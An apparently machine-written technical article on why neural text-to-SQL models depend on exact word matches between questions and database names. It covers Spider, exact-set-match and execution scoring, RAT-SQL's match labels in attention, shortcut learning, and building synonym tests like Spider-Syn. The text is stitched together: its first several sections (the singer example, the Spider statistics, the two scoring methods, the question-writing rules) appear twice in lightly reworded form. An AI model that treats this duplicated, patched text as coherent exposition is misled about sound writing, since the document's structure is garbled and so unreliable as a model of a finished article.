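# Exact word matching in neural language models: why synonyms break it and how to diagnose the failure

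## Matching words in a request to names in a database

Exact word matching connects a request to a fixed name by finding the same word in both. Programs that answer questions from a database need some way to make this connection, because the database's designer chose the names in it and the person asking the question chooses words freely. If both people choose the same word, matching gives the right answer with very little computation. If the question is about vocalists and the database has a table of singers, the words don't match. A neural language model that depends on matching will then often go wrong, although a human reader would see that the two words mean the same thing. Text-to-SQL, the translation of ordinary questions into database queries, is one of the clearest places to study the problem.

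### One question and its query

Gan, Chen and Purver (2023), in *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, take as their example the question "How many singers do we have". The correct query is short:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM singer
```

A relational database keeps data in tables. Each row describes one thing, here one singer, and each column holds one kind of fact, such as age. SQL is the standard language for getting data out of these tables. In this query, `FROM singer` picks the table, `count(*)` counts its rows, and `SELECT` introduces what the query returns.

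The schema of a database is the list of its tables and columns and the links between them. The schema in this example includes the tables `singer`, `concert` and `singer in concert`. `SELECT`, `count` and `FROM` are part of SQL and stay the same from one database to another, but `singer` is a name from this particular database, and the query will not run if it uses `vocalist` instead. A text-to-SQL system therefore has to produce the exact names in the schema, even when the user's request uses different words.

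Schema linking is the step that joins the two: deciding which words of the request refer to which schema names. Here it takes a single link, from "singers" to `singer`. Another question about the same kind of table, which Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, print, takes more work: "What is the average, minimum, and maximum age for all French singers?" Its query is

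```sql
SELECT avg(age), min(age), max(age)
FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'
```

The words "age" and "singers" correspond to names with almost the same spelling, but "French" corresponds to a column, `country`, that the question never mentions, and to a stored value, `'France'`, that is spelled differently. An English speaker can easily make this connection, but comparing spellings is not enough to find it.

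### Databases the system has never seen

For a long time, researchers trained and tested text-to-SQL systems on one database at a time. Two standard datasets were ATIS, about air travel, and GeoQuery, about geography. By 2018 the best systems scored above 80 percent on them. In *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) thought those scores were inflated. The older datasets had four to ten differently worded questions for each query, and the usual split put some wordings in the training set and others in the test set. A system could therefore do well by memorizing whole queries and picking the right one.

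Training on a single database also makes schema linking easy, but only for that database. If enough people in the training data say "vocalist" when they want the `singer` table, a model can learn that pairing, just as it could learn an arbitrary one. None of those pairings apply when the same model is used on a hospital's database, because the names are new and the model has no examples of how people refer to them.

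Yu and colleagues built Spider to test that situation. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and the queries that answer them, on 200 databases from 138 subject areas. The benchmark has 7,000 training questions, 1,034 development questions (for checking a system while its builders work on it) and 2,147 test questions. Each part uses different databases, with 146 for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing. The total is 206 because the training part also includes six older datasets, whose 1,659 questions are not counted in the 7,000. The organizers kept the test questions private, so the studies of synonyms built on Spider use the 1,034 development questions.

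Yu and colleagues measured how much new databases mattered by training five systems twice, once on a random division of the questions and once on a division by database. TypeSQL, the best system on the random division, got 33.0 percent of the test queries right there but only 8.2 percent when the databases were new. SQLNet fell from 18.3 to 12.4 percent. All five became much worse at choosing columns in particular. These systems are weak by later standards and the absolute numbers no longer mean much, but the comparison shows that the difficulty lies in applying what a system has learned about one schema to a new one.

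Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, give three reasons why matching words to database names is hard. Users refer to a column in many ways, most of which differ from its name. The training data may lack both the schema and the phrases people use for it. And sometimes the system has no access to the stored values, so it must connect "French" with `country` without seeing which countries the column contains.

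When a system encounters a column name for the first time, it can use the name's meaning, if it has learned enough English from other text, or the stored values, if it has access to them. It can also use the name's spelling, which requires neither. Many text-to-SQL systems had a built-in feature that marked every word shared by the question and the schema.

### Two ways to mark a query right or wrong

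Scoring SQL queries is harder than it looks because you can write the same query in many ways. Yu and colleagues defined two scores that are still used.

Exact set match accuracy is the share of questions for which the predicted query matches the reference query clause by clause. A script splits both queries into clauses (what to return, which rows to keep, how to sort them and so on) and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so order does not matter. It accepts the prediction only if every clause matches, ignoring values such as `'France'`.

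Execution accuracy compares results. The script runs both queries on the test database and accepts the prediction if they return the same thing.

Suppose a system answers the question about the number of singers with

```sql
SELECT count(singer_id) FROM singer
```

As long as every singer has an id, this query returns the same number as `count(*)`. It passes on execution but fails on exact set match because the `SELECT` clauses differ. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, found real predictions of this type, and one that took the maximum of a column of dates where the reference query sorted the dates and kept the first.

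A query can also pass exact set match but fail on execution. If a system copies the user's word and writes `WHERE country = 'French'`, the column is correct and exact set match ignores the value, but no row contains that value. In a study of synonyms, exact set match therefore detects failures to link a word to the right table or column but misses failures to link a word to the right stored value.

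Execution can also mislead, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck. Zhong and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the predictions of 21 systems. For each development question they assembled a set of databases, 42 on average, filled with random data and selected so that small changes to the reference query would alter its result on at least one of them. They counted a prediction as correct only if its result matched the reference query's on every database. After they fixed a bug in the official script, exact set match rejected correct queries at an average rate of 2.6 percent, and at 8.1 percent for the worst-affected system. Execution on the single original database accepted wrong queries at an average rate of 6.5 percent. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two systems a point or two apart, but they could not produce a twenty-point drop. The Spider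 team adopted the stricter test as its official score in November 2020, according to the project's code repository, *Spider* (2018), but much of the work on synonyms still reports exact set match.

### Whose words the questions use

The students who wrote Spider's questions worked in a web tool that showed the names and contents of every table, and they wrote each question together with its SQL. They very likely reused some of those names in their questions.

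The rules for writing questions also encouraged wording that matched the column names. Yu and colleagues ruled out ambiguous questions such as "What is the most popular class at University X?", where "popular" might refer to ratings or to enrollment. They preferred to specify the class that the most students are taking, which clearly refers to a column called `student_enrollment`. They also excluded questions that need outside knowledge, such as a request for the employees who "report to John", because the database has a column for managers and a reader has to know that people report to their managers. In the schemas, they rewrote abbreviated column names like `stu_id` as ordinary words, "student id".

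I think these choices were made with care. The aim was to test whether systems could compose complicated queries, and vague questions or cryptic column names would have got in the way. Native speakers also reviewed the questions, and annotators added rewordings of some of them for variety. Still, clear questions and readable column names together made the wording of the two more similar.

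## Matching words in a request to names in a database

Exact word matching connects a request to a fixed name by finding the same word in both. Programs that answer questions from a database need some way to make this connection, because the database's designer chose its names and the person asking chooses words freely. If both choose the same word, matching gives the right answer with very little computation. But if the question is about vocalists and the database has a table of singers, the words don't match. A neural language model that depends on matching will then often go wrong, although a human reader would see that the two words mean the same thing. Text-to-SQL, the translation of ordinary questions into database queries, is one of the clearest places to study this problem.

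### One question and its query

Gan, Chen and Purver (2023), in *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, take as their example the question "How many singers do we have". The correct query is short:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM singer
```

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, here a singer, and each column holds one kind of fact, such as age. SQL is the standard language for getting data out of these tables. In this query, `FROM singer` picks the table, `count(*)` counts its rows, and `SELECT` introduces what the query returns.

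The schema of a database is the list of its tables and columns and the links between them. The schema in this example includes the tables `singer`, `concert` and `singer in concert`. `SELECT`, `count` and `FROM` mean the same in any database, but `singer` is a name from this schema, and the query will not run if a program writes `vocalist` instead. So a text-to-SQL system has to produce names from a fixed list, given a request from someone who may never have seen it.

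Schema linking is the step that joins the two: deciding which words of the request refer to which schema names. Here it takes a single link, from "singers" to `singer`. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, print a question that takes more work: "What is the average, minimum, and maximum age for all French singers?" Its query is

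```sql
SELECT avg(age), min(age), max(age)
FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'
```

The words "age" and "singers" correspond to database names with almost the same spelling, but "French" corresponds to the column `country`, which does not appear in the question, and to the stored value `'France'`, which is spelled differently. Comparing whole words will not find this link, although it is obvious to anyone who knows English.

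### Databases the system has never seen

Many older text-to-SQL datasets, including ATIS (air travel) and GeoQuery (geography), used one database for both training and testing. By 2018 the best systems scored above 80 percent on these two. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, thought those scores were inflated. The older datasets had roughly four to ten differently worded questions for each SQL query, and the usual split put some wordings in the training set and others in the test set. A system could therefore do well by memorizing whole queries and picking the right one.

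Training on a single database also makes schema linking easier, but only for that database. If enough people in the training data say "vocalist" when they want the `singer` table, a model can learn that pairing. The pairing is useless on a hospital's database, where the names are new and the model has no examples of how people refer to them.

Yu and colleagues built the Spider benchmark to test that situation. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and the queries that answer them, using 200 databases from 138 subject areas. The benchmark has 7,000 training questions, 1,034 development questions (for checking a system while its builders work on it) and 2,147 test questions. Each part uses different databases, with 146 for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing. These total 206 rather than 200 because the training part also includes six older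 datasets, whose 1,659 questions are not counted in the 7,000. The organizers kept the test questions private, so studies of synonyms have relied on the development questions.

To see how much new databases mattered, Yu and colleagues trained five systems twice, once on a random division of the questions and once on a division by database. TypeSQL, the best system on the random division, got 33.0 percent of the test queries right on that division but only 8.2 percent when the databases were new. SQLNet fell from 18.3 to 12.4 percent. All five systems became much worse, especially at choosing columns. The systems are weak by later standards, so their absolute scores no longer mean much, but the comparison shows that much of the difficulty lies in choosing columns from new databases.

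*Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why this matching is difficult. Users refer to a column in many ways, most of which differ from its name. The training data may contain neither the schema nor the phrases people use for it. And sometimes the system can't access the stored values, so it must connect "French" with `country` without looking up which countries the column contains.

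When a column name is new to a system, the system can use the name's meaning, if it has learned enough English from other text, or the stored values, if it has access to them. It can also use the spelling, which doesn't require knowing what the name means. Many text-to-SQL systems have had a built-in feature for this, which marks the words a question shares with the schema.

### Two ways to mark a query right or wrong

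SQL usually allows several ways of writing the same query, which makes scoring harder. Yu and colleagues defined two scores.

Exact set match accuracy compares the text of the predicted query with that of the reference query. A script splits both into clauses (such as what to return, which rows to keep and how to sort them) and accepts the prediction only if every clause matches. It treats the contents of each clause as a set, so order does not matter, and ignores values such as `'France'`. The accuracy is the share of questions whose prediction is accepted.

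Execution accuracy compares results. The script runs both queries on the test database and accepts the prediction if they return the same thing.

Suppose a system answers the question about the number of singers with

```sql
SELECT count(singer_id) FROM singer
```

If every singer has an id, this returns the same number as `count(*)`. It passes on execution but fails on exact set match because the `SELECT` clauses differ. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) reports real predictions of this type, and one that took the maximum of a date column where the reference query sorted the dates and kept the first.

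The opposite case is also easy to construct. If a system copies the user's word and writes `WHERE country = 'French'`, its query passes exact set match, which checks the column but ignores the value. The query fails on execution because no row contains that value. In a study of synonyms, exact set match therefore detects failures to link a word to the right table or column, but not failures to link it to the right stored value.

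Execution can also misjudge queries, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck. Zhong and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the predictions of 21 systems. They generated databases of random data and, for each development question, kept a set (42 on average) on which small changes to the reference query would change the result. They counted a prediction as correct only if its results matched those of the reference query on every database in the set. By that standard, exact set match rejected correct queries at an average rate of 2.6 percent, and at 8.1 percent for the worst-affected system, even after they fixed a bug in the official script. Execution on the single original database accepted wrong queries at an average rate of 6.5 percent. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two systems whose scores differ by a point or two.

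The Spider team adopted the stricter test as its official score in November 2020, according to the project's code repository, also titled *Spider* (2018). Both the 2021 and the 2023 papers on synonyms still use exact set match as the score.

### Whose words the questions use

The students who wrote Spider's questions worked in a web tool that showed the names and contents of every table, and they wrote each question together with its SQL. They very likely used some of the names they saw in their questions.

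The rules for writing questions also made their wording easier to match to column names. Yu and colleagues wanted no ambiguity, so they ruled out questions such as "What is the most popular class at University X?", where "popular" might refer to ratings or to enrollment. They preferred to ask for the class that the largest number of students are taking, which is fairly easy to match to a column called `student_enrollment`. They also excluded questions that need outside knowledge, such as a request for the employees who "report to John", which a reader can match to the database's column for managers only by knowing that people report to their managers. In the schemas, they rewrote abbreviated column names as ordinary words, changing `stu_id` to "student id".

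The aim was to test whether systems could compose complicated queries, and vague questions or cryptic column names would have interfered with that. Native speakers also reviewed the questions, and annotators added rewordings of some of them for variety. Still, the choices about questions and the choices about column names both made the two vocabularies more similar.

How often questions repeat the schema's names depends on what one counts. Deng and colleagues counted the questions that name every column the query compares with a value. The share is 39.2 percent in Spider's development set and between zero and 11.4 percent in eight older datasets. The question about French singers fails this strict test because it never mentions `country`, even though it repeats "age" and "singers" from the schema. Gan and colleagues (2021) apply a looser standard and judge that most of Spider's questions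 state the schema's names. Their own editing supports this. To make Spider-Syn, a version of Spider that replaces the schema's words in the questions with synonyms, they changed 5,672 of the 8,034 training and development questions, or 71 percent.

A user who has never seen a database's schema can't borrow its column names when wording a request. For example, one of Spider's databases has a column called `location` that contains only city names, and a user who didn't know this would more naturally ask about the city. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the more general problem in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*. They had people spontaneously name things in five areas where computers were in use, and in each area the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20.

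If two people choose the same word for a thing less than 20 percent of the time, even the most popular column name would, on average, miss more than half of the users. When a share *p₁* of people favor one word, *p₂* another and so on, the chance that two people picked at random agree is *p₁² + p₂² + …*. If that sum is below 0.20, the square of the largest share is too, so the largest share is below about 0.45. A designer who picks a favorite name does worse. In simulations by Furnas and colleagues, access through one designer's word failed 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations. Their remedy was to have the system accept as many alternative names as people use. *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”* (Durusau, 2010) reproduces a passage from their introduction in which they put the gain from such lists at a factor of three to five and mention database queries as one of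 the settings where the problem arises.

The failure rates do not apply directly to text-to-SQL. They concern access by a single word, whereas a full question contains other clues, and a clerk who queries the same database every day will learn its names. The low rate of agreement among people with no list in front of them does apply to new users, who, unlike Spider's annotators, have no such list.

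### When a good cue becomes a shortcut

Two words count as synonyms here if swapping one for the other in a given question doesn't change the correct query. For example, "vocalists" and "singers" are synonyms in the question about how many singers there are. Because this definition depends on the correct query rather than dictionary meanings, two words may be synonyms for one database but not for another.

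Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. The question "How many singers do we have" contains the whole table name `singer`, if we ignore the plural ending. Replacing "singers" with "vocalists" reduces the overlap to zero, but the correct query stays the same.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in every case where the task's meaning stays the same. Lexical overlap fits this definition well. In Spider, the table or column whose name occurs in the question is usually the right one, so training rewards a model for picking it. Using the cue is reasonable, since a shared word is real evidence and a person would use it too. But a model that uses it in place of the meaning of the words has no other way to find the right name when a synonym replaces the shared word.

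An ordinary Spider score cannot distinguish a system that links "singers" to `singer` because it has learned what singers are from one that only compares spellings. When a question repeats the schema's word, both systems write the same query and get the same mark. Testing on new databases rules out memorized queries, but it does not rule out success without understanding, as Yu and colleagues had hoped it would. The same group of students wrote the training and development questions, following the same rules with the schema on the screen, so even questions about unfamiliar databases tend to repeat the names in the schema. By 2021 the best systems scored around 70 percent on Spider's test set, and Gan and colleagues suspected that much of this apparent ability to handle new databases was word matching.

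## How a model comes to depend on shared words

Around 2020, text-to-SQL models usually marked shared words with a built-in feature called exact-match linking. A model can also come to depend on shared words without such a feature, but the built-in version is easier to follow because you can calculate its values by hand.

### Computing the feature

A program computes the feature before the neural network processes the question. It reduces each word to a base form, so "singers" becomes "singer", and compares every question word with every schema name. The value for each pair is the fraction of words in the name that equal the question word.

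Gan and colleagues (2023) work this out for "How many singers do we have". The word "singers" matches the whole name of the table `singer`, which gives 1. It matches one of the three words in `singer in concert`, which gives 0.33, and one of the two words in the column name `singer id`, which gives 0.5. It matches nothing in `concert`. If the user says "vocalists" instead, every value falls to 0:

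| Schema name | "singers" | "vocalists" | Each other word in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| `singer` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `concert` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `singer in concert` | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| `singer id` | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The feature is now zero for both `singer` and `concert`, so it doesn't help the network choose between them. A question about plumbers would also produce zeros, and so would a misspelling, because one extra letter prevents an exact match.

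Gan and colleagues point out that very simple word vectors would give the values in the table. Suppose each word in the dictionary has its own vector, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the words are the same and 0 if they differ, and averaging these products over the words of a schema name gives those values. With these vectors, "vocalist" is no closer to "singer" than "plumber" is. When vectors are learned from large amounts of text, words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. A network could therefore, in principle, compare learned vectors and find both exact matches and near-synonyms with the same calculation.

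### How a match changes the attention score

*RAT-SQL* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the effect of a match is easy to trace. The system is a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It keeps a vector of 256 numbers for each question word, table and column. Eight successive layers each update every vector with a weighted mix of information from all the vectors. The weights are called attention.

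RAT-SQL replaces the graded values with three labels. For every run of one to five words in the question, a program checks whether it equals a schema name (exact match), forms part of one (partial match) or does neither (no match). So "singers" has an exact match with `singer`, a partial match with `singer id` and no match with `concert`. The network learns a vector for each label, and these vectors enter the attention formula:

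```text
eᵢⱼ = xᵢQ · (xⱼK + rᵢⱼ) / √d
αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)
zᵢ  = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (xⱼV + rᵢⱼ)
```

Here *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the current vectors of two items, such as the word "singers" and the table `singer`. *Q*, *K* and *V* are learned matrices. The vector *rᵢⱼ* represents the known relation between the two items, here the match label. The first line computes a score *eᵢⱼ*, and the second turns the scores into weights *αᵢⱼ* that add up to 1. The third mixes the information from all the items in proportion to those weights. Each layer does this eight times in parallel with different matrices, using vectors of length *d* = 32. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing too large.

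Multiplying out the first line separates the two sources of the score:

```text
eᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ · xⱼK) / √d  +  (xᵢQ · rᵢⱼ) / √d
```

The first term depends on the items' own vectors, and the second on the label. If the label changes from exact match to no match and everything else stays the same, the score falls by

```text
xᵢQ · (r_match − r_none) / √d
```

The model learns a separate vector for "no match", so a pair that loses its match also gains the learned effect of "no match". That effect is probably negative, because most schema names that don't appear in a question aren't used in its query. The exponential in the second line magnifies the change. For example, if the score fell by 3, the weight on `singer` relative to any other item would shrink by a factor of *e*³, or about 20.

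A real synonym also changes the first term, because "vocalists" has a different word vector from "singers". If the network has learned to score words with similar meanings highly in this term, `singer` can still receive substantial attention. If it has instead learned to rely on the label, the first term may be too weak to make up for the loss.

The label also acts outside the score. In the third line of the formula, *rᵢⱼ* becomes part of the information that passes to the next layer. It then appears once more after the last layer, when RAT-SQL chooses tables and columns for the query. The probability of choosing table *t* is

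```text
P(t) = Σⱼ λⱼ Lⱼₜ
```

where *λⱼ* is the attention that the query-writing part of the network gives to item *j*, and *Lⱼₜ* is the strength of the alignment between *j* and *t*. The network computes *Lⱼₜ* from a score of the same form as *eᵢⱼ*, with the match label included. An exact match can therefore raise a table's probability directly at the final step, whatever the earlier layers have done.

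RAT-SQL similarly links a question word to any column that contains it as a value. It would link "France" to `country`, but not "French".

### One word, two vectors

A network could in principle detect shared words from their vectors alone, but Wang and colleagues added the label because attention without it failed to do so in all their experiments. By their account, the shared words had identical representations at the start. They suggest that a Transformer mixes information from different positions so much that, after two or more layers, its vectors no longer correspond clearly to single words.

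Gan and colleagues (2023) blame an earlier stage, the encoders, which turn words into the vectors that attention operates on. The basic version of RAT-SQL has three encoders of similar size and structure, one each for the question, table names and column names. Each has its own parameters, which start from different values. The word "singer" starts with the same word vector wherever it occurs, but the question encoder and the table encoder turn it into two unrelated vectors. On this account, the representations that Wang and colleagues call identical already differ before they reach the attention layers.

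The attention formula shows why separate encoders make matching harder to learn. With a single encoder, the two occurrences of "singer" get similar vectors. The network can then learn to match words in general, including words that never occurred in training, by making *Q* and *K* similar, because any vector will then score highly against a near-copy of itself. With separate encoders, the network has to learn how one encoder's vectors correspond to the other's, well enough to handle new words from new databases. Spider's several thousand training questions may not be enough. The match label avoids this problem because it means the same thing for every word.

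Separate encoders also make synonyms harder to handle. The word vectors for "vocalist" and "singer" are probably close together, and a single encoder can preserve that closeness. But if one word goes through the question encoder and the other through the table encoder, the network has to learn how to compare the two outputs.

To test their explanation, Gan and colleagues built a version of RAT-SQL with a single encoder that reads the question and the schema as one sequence. Removing the match feature lowered this version's accuracy on Spider by 3.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the original. This is good evidence that the encoder's design matters, but weaker evidence about the role of separate parameters in particular, because the new version also lets the question and the schema serve as context for each other, and it averages the vectors of all the words in a name, whereas the original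 used the encoder's state after the last word. The explanation that Wang and colleagues proposed could still explain the remaining 3.8-point drop.

The word vectors add two further difficulties. The basic version of RAT-SQL uses GloVe, a fixed list with one vector per word. Every word missing from the list gets the same "unknown" vector, so two unfamiliar column names can become indistinguishable, although comparing their spellings would tell them apart. Adding vectors to represent a name of several words can also lose information, as with `bandmate id`, whose two words have GloVe vectors that point in partly opposite directions.

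BERT, a pretrained language model, handles both cases better. It splits unfamiliar words into known pieces, and it adjusts each word's vector to the words around it. Systems that use BERT normally pass the question and the schema through it together, so they also have a single encoder. Gan and colleagues argue that a pretrained model would still need the match feature if it encoded the two separately, as designers might want for a schema too large to fit in the model's input, but they did not test this. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey from November 2026, describes some current systems that join the question and schema in one input and others that encode them separately and combine them later.

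### Why training favors the cue

A network's design determines which cues it can use, and training determines how much it uses each one. In text-to-SQL, training adjusts the network to make the correct query more probable. Like a Spider score, this objective does not measure whether the network found its tables and columns by meaning or by spelling.

Once a network can get the right answer from one cue, training does little to teach it another. Under the usual training objective, each example pushes up the score of the correct choice by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that a database has 20 tables and an untrained network gives each a probability of 0.05, so 1 − *p* is 0.95. If the network has learned to use the match label and gives the correct table a probability of 0.98, 1 − *p* is only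 0.02, and an example that could have taught it what "singer" means has almost no effect.

A cue becomes dominant if it is usually right and easy to use. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied how these two properties interact. In their experiments, a "target" feature always determines the correct answer, and a "spurious" feature usually occurs with it in the training data. They varied the evidence against the spurious feature, meaning the share of training examples in which it occurs without the target. They also measured each feature's extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect it, by counting the bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and trains a classifier as the labels arrive. An easily detected feature takes few bits because the classifier soon predicts most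 of the labels.

The simplest experiment used sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned the correct rule even if only one training example in a thousand had a 2 without a 1. The researchers then changed the target to whether the first and last numbers were equal. Detecting this took about 398,000 bits, compared with 370 for the spurious feature, and the network still made errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

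All the networks did well on sequences that contained both features, but some failed on sequences that contained only the target. A text-to-SQL model faces the same situation when a question mentions "vocalists". That word refers to the right table, so the target is present, but the shared word is missing.

Lovering and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned BERT, T5 and others on 20 artificial datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the target feature was whether a word such as "ever" was in a position that grammar allows, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. They measured how much contrary evidence each model needed before it followed the target almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the less evidence the model needed, with a rank correlation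 of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned it even with no contrary evidence.

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause, and their tasks involved classifying sequences and sentences, not writing queries. Applying their result to schema linking is therefore an inference, though I find it persuasive for RAT-SQL. A program computes the match label and gives it to the network, which makes the label far easier to extract than the link in meaning, especially when the link must be extracted through separate encoders.

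Spider's questions, which often repeat column names, also seem to provide little evidence against the cue. *KaggleDBQA* (2021), a text-to-SQL benchmark built on real databases, has much less overlap, probably because its question writers saw descriptions of the columns instead of their names. However, overlap counts do not measure how often a column name in a question is the wrong one, which would be the closest equivalent of the contrary evidence that Lovering and colleagues varied.

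Pretraining can change which features are easy for a model to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports experiments in which RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, was fine-tuned on data that fit a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well. The model tended to follow the grammatical rule only after pretraining on a large amount of data. The fine-tuning method seems to matter less. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the work of Lovering and colleagues to reinforcement learning and finds the same bias towards features that are easier to extract.

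### Dependence without a matching feature

Most current language models have no match label, but they can still detect shared words. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. If the question and the schema both contain the token "singer", both occurrences start with the same vector. If the matrices *Q* and *K* give identical vectors a high score, attention can then connect the two occurrences without a lemmatizer, in the way described for a single encoder.

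In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) showed that a two-layer model with 33 million parameters had come to depend on shared words. They trained it on synthetic requests such as "Show me the salary from employees", in which every table and column name matched the schema exactly. They then changed the names in either the request or the schema and observed which change affected the model's query. The model took table names from the schema, but it had learned to copy column names from the request. This always worked in training because the user's word was always the column's name. If someone asked this model for "earnings", it would presumably write a query for a column that doesn't exist.

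The experiment shows that training on matching names can produce a shortcut in a model with no matching feature. It also shows that the shortcut can take a different form, because a model can copy a word from the request without finding the same word in the schema. The researchers then trained models of the same size on data with synonyms, and these exceeded 85 percent accuracy on the hardest synonym set they reported. The first model's size therefore does not explain why it took the shortcut. However, both the model and the data are far simpler than those used in practice.

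The evidence for larger models is less direct. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that sentences with many words in common often have similar internal vectors even when their meanings differ. The effect weakened in later layers but did not disappear. They suggest that it originates in pretraining, because surface cues help a model predict the next word. They did not test whether this similarity leads a model to choose the wrong table.

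Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to schema linking in *AttnLink*. They gave language models a question and a list of columns, told them to copy one relevant name, and measured the attention on each column just before the model produced output. A single attention head ranked the columns well without additional training. With Qwen3.5-9B, the ranking scored 92.3 out of 100 on Spider, 79.8 on BIRD and 67.8 on a part of Spider 2.0. The score is highest on Spider, where questions repeat column names most readily, as one would expect if the attention followed shared words. But attention that followed meaning would also work well on Spider, and the other two benchmarks are harder in other ways too. Replacing the shared words and measuring the ranking again would separate the two explanations.

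### What a literal match is worth

Models' reliance on exact word matches is often justified, because people who design databases usually choose names that describe the contents. A column called `age` very likely contains ages. Gan and colleagues (2021) call exact matches a good starting point, even though they set out to show the dangers of relying on them. When they made Spider-Syn, they did not replace "id", "age", "name" and "year" with synonyms, because these are the most standard words for what they describe.

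Matching words can also be more precise than comparing meanings. One of Spider's databases has an item called `country`, for the country where a person was born, and another called `nationality`. The two words are close in meaning, so a model that compared only meanings could easily confuse them. If a user asks about nationality, the literal match identifies the right item.

Word matches can also mislead a model. One Spider question asks for the stadium with the "highest average attendance", and the database has columns named `Highest` and `average`. The correct query sorts the stadiums by `average`. The system LGESQL produced a query that groups the stadiums by `Highest` and then averages the `average` column, one of the wrong answers printed in Gan and colleagues (2023). LGESQL very likely treated "highest" as a column name, and "average" as both a column name and an instruction to compute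 an average.

Such false matches are a reason to check a match against the rest of the question, but the trouble with synonyms has more to do with how a model treats a missing match. As an invented example, suppose that questions mention the right column by name 90 percent of the time, and any given wrong column 5 percent of the time. A match then favors a column by 18 to 1 (0.90 / 0.05), and a missing match counts against it by 9.5 to 1 (0.95 / 0.10). If users don't know the schema and name the right column only 20 percent of the time, a match still favors the column by 4 to 1, but a missing match counts against it by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.95 / 0.80). A model that has learned from the first kind of question would therefore be roughly right to trust a match from the second kind of user, but badly wrong to rule out a column for lack of one.

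Such a model has no fallback, such as the meaning of the names, the stored values or a list of synonyms, so the matches that remain can lead it to the wrong table. For example, in the question "How many vocalists have never appeared in a concert?", the word "concert" matches the table `concert` exactly and `singer in concert` partially. But the query has to count rows of `singer`, which has no match in the question.

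## Building a synonym test whose answers still hold

A synonym test takes questions with known answers, replaces some of the words, and checks whether a system still gives the same answers. The test is fair only if those answers are still correct. If replacing "singers" with "vocalists" makes the system pick the wrong table, the system has made a mistake. Replacing "singers" with "songs" would be a mistake in the test, because it changes the meaning of the question. A replacement is valid if a competent reader would still give the original query for the reworded question.

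### Which words to replace, and where

Spider contains the question "How many dog pets are raised by female students?" "Pets" and "students" are schema words because they refer to tables. "Dog" and "female" refer to stored values, `'dog'` and `'F'`. "How many" refers to nothing in this database.

A test of schema linking has to replace schema words. Replacing value words instead tests whether the system can find the right entry in a column. Replacing unrelated words, such as "how many" with "what number of", is a useful comparison. If accuracy falls just as much, the system probably has trouble with unusual wording in general.

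A test writer can also leave the question unchanged and rename the table or column. This removes the exact match, just as rewording the question does, but it represents a different situation. Rewording represents a user who doesn't know the schema, and the correct query stays the same. Renaming represents a different database designer, and it takes more bookkeeping because the correct query has to change too. In *EvoSchema* (2026), a benchmark of altered schemas, renaming a column also means renaming the columns in other tables that refer to it.

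A new name can also conflict with another name in the database, which the rules of *EvoSchema* forbid. In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) created such conflicts on purpose to make questions ambiguous. They had ChatGPT suggest two synonyms for a table or column and put both in the schema in place of the original. "How many singers do we have?" then has two correct queries, one of which counts the rows of a table called `performer`. If this happens by accident in a synonym test, the scoring script will accept one correct query and reject the other.

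### How Spider-Syn came about

Gan and colleagues made Spider-Syn by replacing words in Spider's questions while keeping its schemas and queries. They based the replacements on how people speak, without looking at a model's errors, which makes Spider-Syn a natural test. In a worst-case test, a program searches for replacements that make a particular model fail.

Four graduate students in computer science edited the questions after training on a detailed guideline and sample questions. Each could start only after the whole team had approved a trial batch. The team sorted the questions by domain because some synonyms work in only one domain. "Number" and "code" usually mean different things, but in an aviation database "flight code" can replace "flight number". The students mostly chose common words and could also use phrases. They did not replace the four reserved words ("id", "age", "name"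 and "year").

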